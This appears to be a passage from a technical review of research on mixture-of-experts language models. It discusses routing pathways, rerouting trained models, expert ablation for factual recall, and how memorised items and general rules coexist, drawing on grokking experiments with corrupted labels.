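Gu and colleagues don't report averages over repeated training runs for the main results. Each score is the best of a model's last five checkpoints. They give a standard deviation of about 0.28 points for one comparison, which combined PathMoE with X-MoE, but don't explain what varied. If 0.28 is the variation between runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. A gain of 2.09 points would then be very unlikely to arise by chance, but the 0.42-point gain in the combined comparison could easily do so.

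The variation may be larger. The unrestricted model in the path-limit experiment scored 48.71, which matches none of the PathMoE models in the main comparison. Gu and colleagues don't specify its block size, but if it used blocks of four, two runs of the same design differed by 0.9 points. On a second web corpus, one router for all layers scored 50.63 per cent and blocks of eight scored 50.09, the reverse of their order on the first corpus. Both still scored higher than separate routers, which scored 49.79.

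The headline comparison changes two things at once, because the ordinary model trained with the load-balancing penalty and PathMoE trained without it. Gu and colleagues report all four combinations in an appendix:

| | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Separate routers | 47.53 | 47.98 |
| One router per block of four | 48.14 | 49.62 |

Sharing routers raised accuracy by 0.61 points when both models had the penalty and by 1.64 when neither did. The rest of the 2.09-point difference comes from removing the penalty. Gu and colleagues report only accuracy for this breakdown, so it is unknown how much of the improvement in perplexity comes from removing the penalty. The 16-billion-parameter comparison avoids this problem because both models trained without the penalty. However, separate routers may need the penalty more when there are 64 experts per layer.

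A shared router also learns from the tokens of four layers instead of one, so it may simply become a better router. The block size is another source of doubt, because Gu and colleagues chose it by comparing scores on the benchmarks they report. To isolate the effect of concentrated paths, they could keep separate routers and add a training penalty for using many different paths. They list such path-aware regularisation as unexplored.

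A test on the trained models suggests that PathMoE's better generalisation doesn't come from greater reliance on exact paths. Gu and colleagues shuffled the expert indices at every layer, which sent tokens to the wrong experts. Perplexity rose by 5,328 per cent in the ordinary model, to about 700, and by 237 per cent in PathMoE, to about 41. They interpret PathMoE's smaller rise as robustness.

PathMoE also produces a different kind of sharing from that in the OLMoE study. A shared router makes one token's choices more alike from layer to layer, which is closer to pathway consistency than to pathway distance. Gu and colleagues didn't measure whether two related texts followed more similar routes. On the two benchmarks they plotted, the accuracy gap between PathMoE and ordinary routing stayed roughly constant throughout training. If shared paths worked by speeding up a late shift from memorising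 to generalising, the gap should have widened and then narrowed as the slower model caught up.

By contrast, *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) presents evidence that different routing arrangements reach the same quality in language modelling. The researchers used very simple experts of rank 1, which can each write in only one direction, and extended the test to rank 16 in a four-layer model with 256 experts. They concede that the result may not hold for more varied designs, that it concerns only perplexity, and that routing may still affect how fast a model reaches its best quality. The last point could reconcile the two findings, since PathMoE's models may not have reached their best quality.

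### Rerouting a finished model

Changing a trained model's routing leaves its experts unchanged, so any change in the answers must come from the new routes. In *C3PO*, Li, Li and Zhou (2025) reported the largest effects. Two of the three also wrote the OLMoE pathway study. For each test question, C3PO finds similar questions in a reference set that the model answered correctly and uses them to adjust the routing weights. It adjusts these weights only for the question's last token, in the last five layers, and only for the 20 highest-ranked experts in each layer.

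They tested three ways of making the adjustment:

- Mode finding moves the question's routing weights towards the most common pattern among reference questions with similar weights.
- Kernel regression blends the question's weights with the average weights of reference questions on similar subjects.
- Neighbourhood gradient descent looks for weights that make the model more likely to give the correct answers to those reference questions, and applies them to the test question.

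OLMoE's average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks rose from 69.9 per cent to 72.4 with mode finding, 76.9 with kernel regression and 79.2 with gradient descent. Gradient descent also raised the accuracy of DeepSeekMoE, an MoE model with 16.4 billion parameters, from 66.4 to 74.4 per cent. Adding similar solved questions to the prompt instead raised OLMoE's accuracy to 73.7 per cent.

Li, Li and Zhou conclude that pre-trained routers fall 10 to 20 points short of the best possible pathways. They estimate this gap using an "oracle" that adjusts the weights using the correct answer to the test question. With up to 100 adjustable weights and a known answer, gradient descent can often push the model towards the right answer. A router that sees only the question might not be able to choose the same routes.

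Su, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rewiring Experts on the Fly*, used no reference questions. Their method adds a small vector to the router's scores in each layer and adjusts it to lower the model's next-token loss on the prompt. It repeats the adjustment after every 128 generated tokens, using the text so far. Lyu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *Routing by Analogy*, used a labelled reference set. For each token in the set, they changed the router scores slightly to make the correct next token more likely, then stored the corrected scores. At test time, each router looks up the most similar stored token and mixes its corrected scores with its own, giving them more weight when the match is closer.

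The table shows the change in average accuracy. The benchmarks differ between studies, so only rows from the same study are directly comparable.

| Method | OLMoE | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| C3PO, gradient descent (Li, Li and Zhou) | +9.3 | +8.0 |
| C3PO, rerun by Su and colleagues | +0.8 | −2.8, −1.9 |
| Adjustment on the prompt (Su and colleagues) | +2.6 | +2.7, +1.9 |
| Stored corrections (Lyu and colleagues) | +0.7 | +0.6, +0.7 |
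| Fine-tuning the routers alone (Lyu and colleagues) | −1.4 | −3.2, −0.7 |

Su and colleagues reran C3PO with 100 reference examples per benchmark instead of thousands, and most of their tasks required a written solution or a program instead of a choice between options. But when Lyu and colleagues tried C3PO on OLMoE with multiple-choice questions, MMLU accuracy rose by 1.3 points, compared with 7.7 in the original, and accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell by 3 points. They used about 1,800 reference questions, compared with 16,000 in the original. The original gains may therefore depend on a large reference set or on settings that Li, Li and Zhou selected using their benchmark averages.

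The smaller gains are more credible. Lyu and colleagues' three improvements were all statistically significant across their combined benchmarks. In OLMoE, the gains came mainly from inputs that were hard for the model to predict. On medical licensing questions, for example, accuracy rose by 6.3 points in the least predictable third and fell by 1.1 in the most predictable. A router seems to choose poor routes for some unfamiliar inputs, and better routes through the same experts can correct some of the errors.

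However, most changes to routing don't help. Su and colleagues' method gives more weight to layers that score highly on a measure of router confidence, and it raised DeepSeek-V2-Lite's average accuracy from 50.89 to 53.59 per cent. Adjusting randomly chosen layers instead lowered accuracy to 49.77 per cent, and adjusting all layers lowered it slightly, to 50.68 per cent.

### Whether the better routes are more shared

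These experiments show that routing affects accuracy, but not that accuracy improves because related texts come to use more similar routes.

Su and colleagues measured edit distance, following the OLMoE study. On programming problems, the values were above 0.35 in layers 18 to 22 and below 0.05 in layers 5 to 10. Su and colleagues interpret these values as how much rerouting changed each layer. A text's route can change this much by moving either towards or away from the routes of related texts, so the values don't show whether pathway sharing increased.

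C3PO's kernel regression comes closest to testing the effect of sharing, because it makes a question's routing more like that of related questions. It raised accuracy on OLMoE by 7 points. But Li, Li and Zhou kept only reference questions that the model had answered correctly, so the gain could come from copying successful routes rather than from similarity itself. Mode finding, which moves a question towards the routes most common among its neighbours regardless of subject, raised accuracy by only 2.5 points. Gradient descent produced the largest gain, though its objective does not require routes to converge.

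The changes also affected only the last token and the last five layers, just before the model produces its answer. Rerouting there could shift the model's preference between answer options without changing how it processes the question. When Li, Li and Zhou adjusted single layers or small groups of layers instead, they gained least from the middle layers, where shared token paths are the best evidence of shared meaning.

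Lyu and colleagues found that copying the corrected route of the single most similar token worked better than averaging the routes of several, which is evidence against a benefit from sharing. On medical questions, going from one neighbour to ten lowered accuracy by 0.7 points in OLMoE, 1.0 in GPT-OSS-20B and 1.5 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They suggest that helpful routes are rare and that extra neighbours dilute them. If related inputs did best on a common route, averaging should have done little harm. But the extra neighbours are also less similar, so the test doesn't rule out a benefit from sharing among very close matches.

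A direct test would use OLMoE's public checkpoints and change only how much texts share pathways. At a checkpoint before the reported convergence, researchers could move each problem's routing weights part of the way towards the average for related texts, including those the model had handled badly. As a control, they could move the weights equally far towards the average for an unrelated subject. If sharing causes generalisation, the move towards related texts should raise accuracy and the control should not. The gain should also be smaller at later checkpoints, because training has already made most of the change by then.

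## How memorised items and general rules share one network

Li and colleagues interpret the convergence of pathways in OLMoE as general rules replacing memorised items. This assumes that a network handles the two differently and that one can replace the other. Three arrangements are plausible. A network could keep stored items and the general rule in separate subnetworks, which compete to decide each answer. The rule's subnetwork could replace the one for stored items during training. Or the network could recall an item by adding a stored detail to machinery that it also uses for everything else.

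Researchers can tell these apart by removing parts of a trained network:

| Arrangement | After removing the stored details | After removing the general machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Separate subnetworks | The rule still works | Recall still works |
| Replacement | Late in training, little is left to remove | Nothing works |
| Recall built on general machinery | The rule still works | Neither works |

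Separate subnetworks and layered recall differ only in the last column of the table. Most experiments on MoE models have removed the parts that seem to hold particular facts, so they can't distinguish between the two.

### Extra experts help recall most

Adding experts gives an MoE model more parameters without much more computation per token. In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) investigated what the extra parameters are good for, beginning with two proofs about single-layer transformers.

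Their proof about storage concerns n random inputs, each with an arbitrary label of +1 or −1, so that no rule can help. There are 2ⁿ possible lists of labels. A model with W parameters of c bits each can take at most 2^(cW) forms, so it needs at least n/c parameters to be able to store any list. A dense model uses all of them on every input. An MoE model can divide the inputs among K experts, each of which stores about n/K labels. If each token's vector has m numbers, and constants and logarithmic factors are left out, the number of parameters active on one input is about

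n/K + Km

where the second term covers the router. For a million inputs, with m = 100 and K = 100, that comes to 20,000 active parameters out of about a million in total. Inputs that share an expert in this construction have no rule in common. They share only a place of storage.

The other proof concerns reasoning about a graph, a set of points joined by edges. The model has to decide whether a path of exactly two edges joins a given start to a given end, so it must find a point that neighbours both. But attention compresses the whole list of edges into one vector before any expert runs, and if the vector is too narrow, the necessary information is lost. Adding experts doesn't widen the vector, and if the total number of parameters stays fixed, the width must shrink by a factor of √K for K experts. A dense model of width 1,024 has about as many parameters as an MoE model with 64 experts and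 a width of only 128. With enough experts, the MoE model can't solve a problem that the dense model can. The proof doesn't cover models with several layers, which can spread the search for a shared neighbour over many steps.

Jelassi and colleagues then trained 12-layer models on one task of each kind. To test storage, they used invented phone books that paired five-letter names with eight-digit numbers. The books had between 100,000 and 3 million entries, and a model's score was the size of the largest book for which it could recall at least 90 per cent of the sampled numbers exactly. The names don't predict the numbers, so this is both verbatim and exception memorisation. MoE models stored as much as dense models with the same total number of parameters, even when only 2 of 64 experts ran for each token.

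The paper also reports that an MoE model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many parameters. This is hard to reconcile with the set-up, since the widest dense model the paper describes would have only about 90 million parameters outside its embeddings. The match in total parameters is safer to rely on.

In the reasoning test, models trained on a million graphs had to find the shortest path in 1,000 new graphs of 50 points each. Adding experts did not consistently improve accuracy. Accuracy depended mainly on the number of active parameters, which in these models is set by the width.

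Jelassi and colleagues found a similar contrast after pre-training 20-layer models on about 63 billion tokens. MoE models matched dense models with the same total number of parameters on questions about world knowledge, but did worse on common sense and mathematics. That comparison puts MoE models at a disadvantage, because they do far less computation per token than dense models of the same total size. When the researchers instead compared models with equal validation perplexity, the MoE models were better at world knowledge and about as good at reasoning.

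A further test addressed memorising versus generalising more directly by comparing accuracy on 6,319 mathematics problems from the training data with accuracy on similar test problems. Above 159 million parameters, the gap was wider for MoE models than for dense ones, although every model had trained on the problems only once. Some memorisation of individual problems can therefore happen in a single pass, and extra experts seem to increase it.

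In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) found a stronger version of this contrast. They trained 16-layer models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on 125 billion tokens, and varied how many experts ran for each token. More experts always lowered the training loss and improved factual recall on TriviaQA. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, adding experts improved results up to a point and then made them worse. Neither reinforcement learning after pre-training nor extra computation at test time removed this difference.

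Reasoning was best at about 20 training tokens per parameter, which for the corpus used means a model of roughly 6 billion parameters. OLMoE trained on about 740 tokens per parameter. If the same optimum held for its much longer run, OLMoE was far from having too many experts.

Recall and reasoning tasks are harder to separate than either study suggests. Nakamura and colleagues classify HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description, as a memorisation task, while Jelassi and colleagues classify it as a commonsense reasoning task. Nakamura and colleagues could widen or narrow the gap between their two kinds of task by changing the learning rate or the initial parameters, so the number of experts isn't the only cause of the gap. Because these experiments compare whole models, they can't show whether recall and reasoning use different experts within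 one model.

### Switching off the experts behind a fact

The most specific evidence that a fact can depend on particular experts comes from Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*. A model may answer a question correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. For example, it might know which species first made stone tools when asked in English but not in Bengali. The researchers asked GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B several hundred obscure questions in 12 to 42 languages each and logged the routing. For each question, they looked for experts with clearly higher routing weights in the languages where the model was right than in the languages where it was wrong.

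This gave an average of 20 experts per question in GLM-4.5-Air and 17 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 0.3 per cent of the total. Bandarkar and colleagues then moved those experts to the bottom of the router's ranking, so that others replaced them, and asked the question again. The table shows how many correct answers became wrong.

| Experts switched off | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Those linked to the question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
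| Those linked to a different question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| A random set of the same size | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The middle row is meant to show that the experts are specific to one fact, but an expert linked to another question may not run on the question being tested, in which case switching it off changes nothing. The experts in the top row were chosen because they carried extra weight on the question being tested. A stricter control would switch off experts that were equally active on that question but had no link to whether the answer was right.

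The results also apply only to facts the model recalled unreliably. Bandarkar and colleagues needed wrong answers for comparison, and switching experts off had much less effect when the model was right in more than 80 per cent of languages. Even for these unreliable facts, about half or more of the correct answers survived. In GLM-4.5-Air, only 18 per cent of questions became unanswerable in every language. The model sometimes gained a correct answer after the experts were switched off, which suggests that it can reach the same fact by more than one route.

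Most experts linked to a question were unique to it and spread across the layers, with fewer than one per layer on average. Li and colleagues' sample pathways list dozens of experts, so a fact of this kind could move to a different set of experts and barely change the distance between two pathways.

Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) used active experts as controls in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*. They gave a model prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and measured how much higher it scored the true answer, Virginia, than a false one, Milan. Adding noise to the name of the road narrowed this gap. They then restored the output of one layer, or of one expert, to its value in the run without noise and measured how much of the gap returned. They used 128 facts to choose the layer and expert and another 128 to test them.

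In Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring the output of layer 44 raised the preference by 0.90 (in raw score units). Expert 69 in that layer accounted for 0.46 of this, while the other active experts contributed an average of about 0.06. In Mixtral, the chosen expert restored only 0.10, less than the other expert active alongside it, but together the two restored an average of 0.30 more than other pairs. A fact may therefore depend on one expert in one model and on a combination of experts in another.

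Expert 69 behaves more like a general component of fact retrieval whose output differs from fact to fact. It can't be specific to a single fact, because the test included only experts that were active on at least half of the 128 facts used for selection. When Lu and colleagues inserted its output from a different fact, the preference for the right answer fell slightly instead of recovering. Two prompts can therefore use the same expert but get different information from it.

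### Blocking experts in OLMoE

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, tested OLMoE on kinds of fact rather than single facts. For each relation, such as the capital city of a country, they found the 100 most important neurons and identified the experts that contained most of them. They then blocked those experts and measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct answer is always the model's top choice and 0.5 if it is always the second.

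| Relation | No experts blocked | Top 5 blocked | Top 10 blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and capital | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Country and language | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Name and birthplace | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Fruit and inside colour | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Object and category | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

The paper's abstract reports a 76 per cent drop for OLMoE, but the score for capitals fell to 0.76, a drop of 24 per cent. The largest drop in the table is 46 per cent, for the colour of fruit.

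The table doesn't include a comparison in which ten other active experts are blocked, so part of each fall could come from general damage. Expert 56 in layer 13 is also among the top five for capitals, languages and birthplaces, so blocking it can't separate what the model knows about capitals from its general handling of geography or names.

All of the listed OLMoE experts are in the last four of the model's 16 layers, possibly because Li, Wang and colleagues scored each neuron by how much its output directly raised the probability of the right answer. An early neuron that prepares information for later layers would score poorly, even if recall depended on it.

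On ordinary text, OLMoE can lose most of its active experts in one early or middle layer with little effect. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) tests this at 500 token positions in Wikipedia text by removing the active experts with the highest routing weights. Removing seven of the eight active experts raised the average loss by only 0.02 to 0.08 in the five early and middle layers tested, but by 0.43 in the last layer.

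Even in the last layer, the median rise was below 0.02. A minority of tokens accounted for most of the damage, and 5 per cent of tokens had a rise of at least 2.6. These tokens could need specific stored information, but they could equally be rare words or difficult predictions.

This result makes a shared pathway weaker evidence of shared computation. If two texts use the same eight experts in a middle layer, but the model predicts both almost as well without seven of them, that overlap can't matter much for either text. Removing experts from several layers at once might do more damage, because later layers could no longer compensate.

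### Verbatim recall is still untested in MoE pathways

How a model stores facts is only indirect evidence of how it memorises text verbatim. A model can learn that Paris is the capital of France from thousands of differently worded sentences, but to recite a paragraph it must reproduce the exact words in order. No known experiment has switched off experts along an MoE model's pathways and then checked whether the model can still recite a training text.

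The closest study, *Exploiting Structural Memorization for Expert Pathway Recovery in Distributed Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and Li, 2026), found that fine-tuning changes how much a model uses each expert, but that other text from the same domain follows nearly the same routing pattern.

Research on verbatim recall in dense models has focused partly on attention heads, which a router log doesn't record. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that pruning redundant heads suppresses verbatim memorisation. A sequence counts as memorised if the model, given the first k tokens, reproduces the next k exactly while always choosing its most likely token. The test covered 20,000 memorised sequences for each of several Pythia models, which are dense and have public training data, and about 5,000 for GPT-2 XL. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes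 earlier work that found a single early-layer head in GPT-Neo 125M, a small dense model, that attended to rare tokens and was crucial for recalling memorised paragraphs.

If OLMoE works in a similar way, two memorised texts could activate the same experts while attention supplied the details that distinguish them. Researchers could test this by adapting the design of the pruning study. They would collect sequences that OLMoE can reproduce exactly, match them with training sequences that it can't, and switch off the experts that the reproduced sequences use most. They would need to count exact reproductions as well as measure the loss, and compare the results with those from switching off equally active experts elsewhere.

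### A network that learns the rule and the wrong answers

Small networks allow a more exact test, because researchers can choose which training items break the rule and may know in advance what a solution to the rule looks like. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo p, where the answer is the remainder of m + n after division by p, and replaced some of the training answers with random numbers. With p = 97, there are 9,409 possible sums. If half of them are used for training and 35 per cent of those are corrupted, the network has to store about 1,650 random answers to fit the whole training set.

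Their main network had one hidden layer of neurons, each of which squared its input. For this design, an exact solution to modular addition is known. Each neuron turns the two numbers into waves of some frequency s and computes

[cos(a) + cos(b)]², with a = 2πsm/p + φ and b = 2πsn/p + θ

where φ and θ are random offsets. Multiplying out the square produces, among other terms, cos(a + b), which depends on m and n only through their sum. The neuron's output weight for a candidate answer q is another wave of the same frequency, cos(2πsq/p + φ + θ). The product of the two contains the term

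½ cos(2πs(m + n − q)/p)

which no longer includes the offsets. When the network adds up many neurons, the terms that still contain random offsets largely cancel. The remaining cosines all equal 1 if q is the right answer, and mostly cancel if it isn't. For 60 + 50 modulo 97, the right answer is 13. Then m + n − q is 97, and the cosine is 1 at every frequency.

A neuron that applies the rule should therefore have weights that form a regular wave, while one that stores random answers has no reason to. To measure this, Doshi and colleagues split each neuron's weights into frequencies and computed the inverse participation ratio,

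IPR = (sum of the fourth powers of the strengths) / (sum of their squares)²

A neuron with a single frequency scores 1. A neuron with four equally strong frequencies scores 4/16, or 0.25, and one spread evenly over all 97 frequencies scores about 0.01.

Without any regularisation (pressure towards simpler solutions), the network reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy on both the training set, including its wrong answers, and the test set. It had learned addition and memorised the wrong answers. Its neurons fell into two groups, one with high IPR and one with low IPR.

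Doshi and colleagues then removed neurons in order of IPR. When they started from the lowest, the network stopped giving the corrupted answers but stayed accurate on the test set and on correctly labelled training examples. When they started from the highest, test accuracy fell while the network still gave the corrupted answers. Both results fit separate subnetworks, with low-IPR neurons storing the corrupted answers and high-IPR neurons computing the general rule. In the full network, the stored answer overrides the rule on corrupted sums, but the output follows the rule on new ones.

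Removing neurons in both orders gives much stronger evidence than most of the MoE experiments do. The method works because the researchers knew what the rule would look like inside the network. Nobody has a comparable formula for organic chemistry, so there is no equally reliable way to sort OLMoE's neurons into those that apply general knowledge and those that store particular texts.

### When the rule replaces the stored answers

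When Doshi and colleagues added regularisation to the same experiments, the general rule replaced the memorised answers. With enough weight decay (which keeps parameters small), the network first reached high accuracy on both training and test data. Later its training accuracy suddenly dropped to about the share of uncorrupted items, or 65 per cent when 35 per cent of the answers were wrong, while test accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. The network had switched from the corrupted answers to the true ones, although it had never trained on the true answers to those sums.

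Training settings can affect whether separate subnetworks coexist or one replaces the other. Weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, turned the low-IPR neurons into neurons that applied the rule. With batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output, the low-IPR neurons survived, but the network reduced their output and increased that of the others.

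A change in behaviour doesn't show what has changed inside a network. Two networks can both stop giving memorised answers, one because the neurons that stored them have changed their role and the other because those neurons have become less active.

Weight decay favours the rule once there are enough training items, because storing answers takes more parameters for every additional item, while the rule takes a fixed number. Suppose that addition takes 200 neurons and that one neuron can store five answers. Storing 500 training items then takes 100 neurons, which is fewer than the rule needs, but storing 5,000 takes 1,000 neurons. The two methods need the same number of neurons at 1,000 items, and the rule needs fewer above that.

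Wrong answers don't fit the rule, so each one takes extra capacity to memorise. In this example, 50 exceptions need another 10 neurons. The network keeps those neurons only if fitting the exceptions lowers the loss by more than the neurons add to the weight-decay penalty. Stronger weight decay raises the penalty, so the network is less likely to keep them.

Other research on grokking supports parts of this account. Doshi and colleagues cite Varma and colleagues (2023) for investigating the critical amount of data that grokking needs. Nanda and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered the algorithm learned by transformers that had grokked. Merrill and colleagues (2023) attributed grokking to the emergence of sparse subnetworks in sparse parity, a task where a network must work out whether a few relevant digits in a string of 0s and 1s contain an odd number of 1s.

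Doshi and colleagues also found that with too little training data, or too many wrong answers in it, the network memorised everything and never learned to add. With plenty of data, it corrected some of the wrong answers even without regularisation. So memorising first and generalising later, as in the original grokking experiments, is only one of several possible outcomes.

These results are hard to apply to OLMoE. Each update to the small network normally used the whole training set, so the network trained on every wrong answer repeatedly. OLMoE trained on most of its texts only once, and no single rule covers its corpus. The small network is therefore better evidence of what is possible than of what happened in OLMoE.

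### Recall that relies on general machinery

The pruning results can't show whether recall builds on general machinery, because the network had only one hidden layer. It still gave the corrupted answers after losing the neurons that applied the rule, but every hidden neuron read the two numbers directly, and none could use another's result. Recall that builds on the rule needs at least two steps, so the idea has to be tested in deeper networks.

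Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, describe how such recall could work in an MoE model. In their theory, a relation consists of sentence templates, such as "X is in Y", and a table of facts, such as Paris and France. Attention separates the wording of the template from the subject of the sentence. The router uses the template to choose an expert, and the expert uses the subject to look up the fact. They prove that a transformer with one attention step and one MoE step can do this with at most

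L × (number of templates) + N

neurons in the expert for a relation, where L is the maximum length of a template and the table has fewer than N facts. For 3 templates of up to 8 words and a table of just under 500 facts, that is 24 + 500 = 524 neurons.

The two terms correspond to general structure and stored detail inside a single expert. The router sends every sentence about a city's country to the same expert, whether the city is Paris or Madrid, and the facts differ only in what that expert computes. A router log would therefore show that two sentences share a relation, but not whether they state the same fact.

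The theorem shows only that such a model exists. In experiments on synthetic data, Nandakumar and colleagues found that experts matched relations much more clearly when the training objective explicitly gave the router information about the tasks than when they used the usual objectives alone. A model like OLMoE therefore may not arrive at this arrangement by itself.

Recall in trained models may depend on earlier, more general processing. Bandarkar and colleagues raised the router scores of the experts linked to a fact, but this didn't help the model answer correctly in more languages. They suspect that the experts need information from earlier layers that was missing when the model got the answer wrong. Their method couldn't have shown much of this shared processing directly, because it deliberately excluded the first and last layers and about 5 per cent of experts that carried heavy weight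 on many questions.

Li, Wang and colleagues suppressed one attention head in layer 19 of Qwen 1.5-MoE, which roughly halved the average routing weight of the top four experts and lowered the mean reciprocal rank by 29 per cent. Forcing the model to use a particular expert in layer 20 brought the score back to 85 per cent of its original level, which would make up about half of the loss. This is consistent with attention identifying what the question is about and the expert supplying the answer. But part of their causal analysis traces the influence of a head in layer 22 on an expert in layer 21. Information can't flow from a later layer to an earlier one within a single pass through the model, so that result needs an explanation before it can count as evidence.

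None of these experiments fills in the last column of the table at the start. That would require damaging the general computation and checking whether recall of an exception fails too. A study could train a deeper MoE model on arithmetic with some wrong answers, locate the steps that compute ordinary sums, and disrupt them. If the model could then no longer recall the wrong answers either, it must have been using the normal calculation to reach them. Otherwise, it must have stored them by a separate route.

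### What two texts on one pathway can share

Suppose a model has memorised two worked algebra solutions that use the same method but end with different catalogue numbers. The router sends both texts to the same expert with the same weight. One neuron in that expert responds to the method in both texts, another only to the first catalogue number, and a third only to the second. The router log is the same for both texts, and disabling the whole expert damages both. These results look like strong evidence of shared computation, but they don't show that some of the neurons serve only one text. Disabling only the neuron for the first catalogue number removes that number and leaves everything else intact.

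No experiment has yet separated memorised text from general rules inside an MoE expert in this way, but each part of the example has some support. Lu and colleagues found an expert that was active for many facts and contributed something different to each. When Zhou and colleagues disabled important neurons, performance fell almost as much in mathematics as in code, with accuracy on GSM8K dropping to about 1 per cent or less in all six models.

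Items may also use the same experts only because they are stored in the same weights. Suppose a model has memorised a phone book of a million names, and each of its layers has 64 experts and sends each token to two of them. If the names were split evenly, each expert in a layer would process about 31,000 of them. No common rule links these names to their numbers, so routing them more consistently would not help the model guess the number of a new name.

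Pathway convergence in OLMoE is therefore compatible with all three arrangements. Two texts may come to share experts because a general rule has replaced what the model stored about each. The rule and the stored details may instead be in different neurons of those experts, or the details may depend on the rule. Neuron importance can change while routing stays stable, so the model could move from one arrangement to another without its pathways visibly changing.

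Researchers could test whether a shared expert holds separate details for each text or a common mechanism by studying pairs of texts that OLMoE can recite and whose pathways have converged. Within the experts that both texts use, they would disable the neurons most important for one text, then check whether the model can still recite each text and solve new problems on the same subject. If the model loses only that text, the shared expert holds separate details. If it does worse on both texts and the new problems, the disabled neurons are part of a mechanism that all of these tasks use. Repeating the test at earlier checkpoints would show whether that mechanism grew as the pathways converged.
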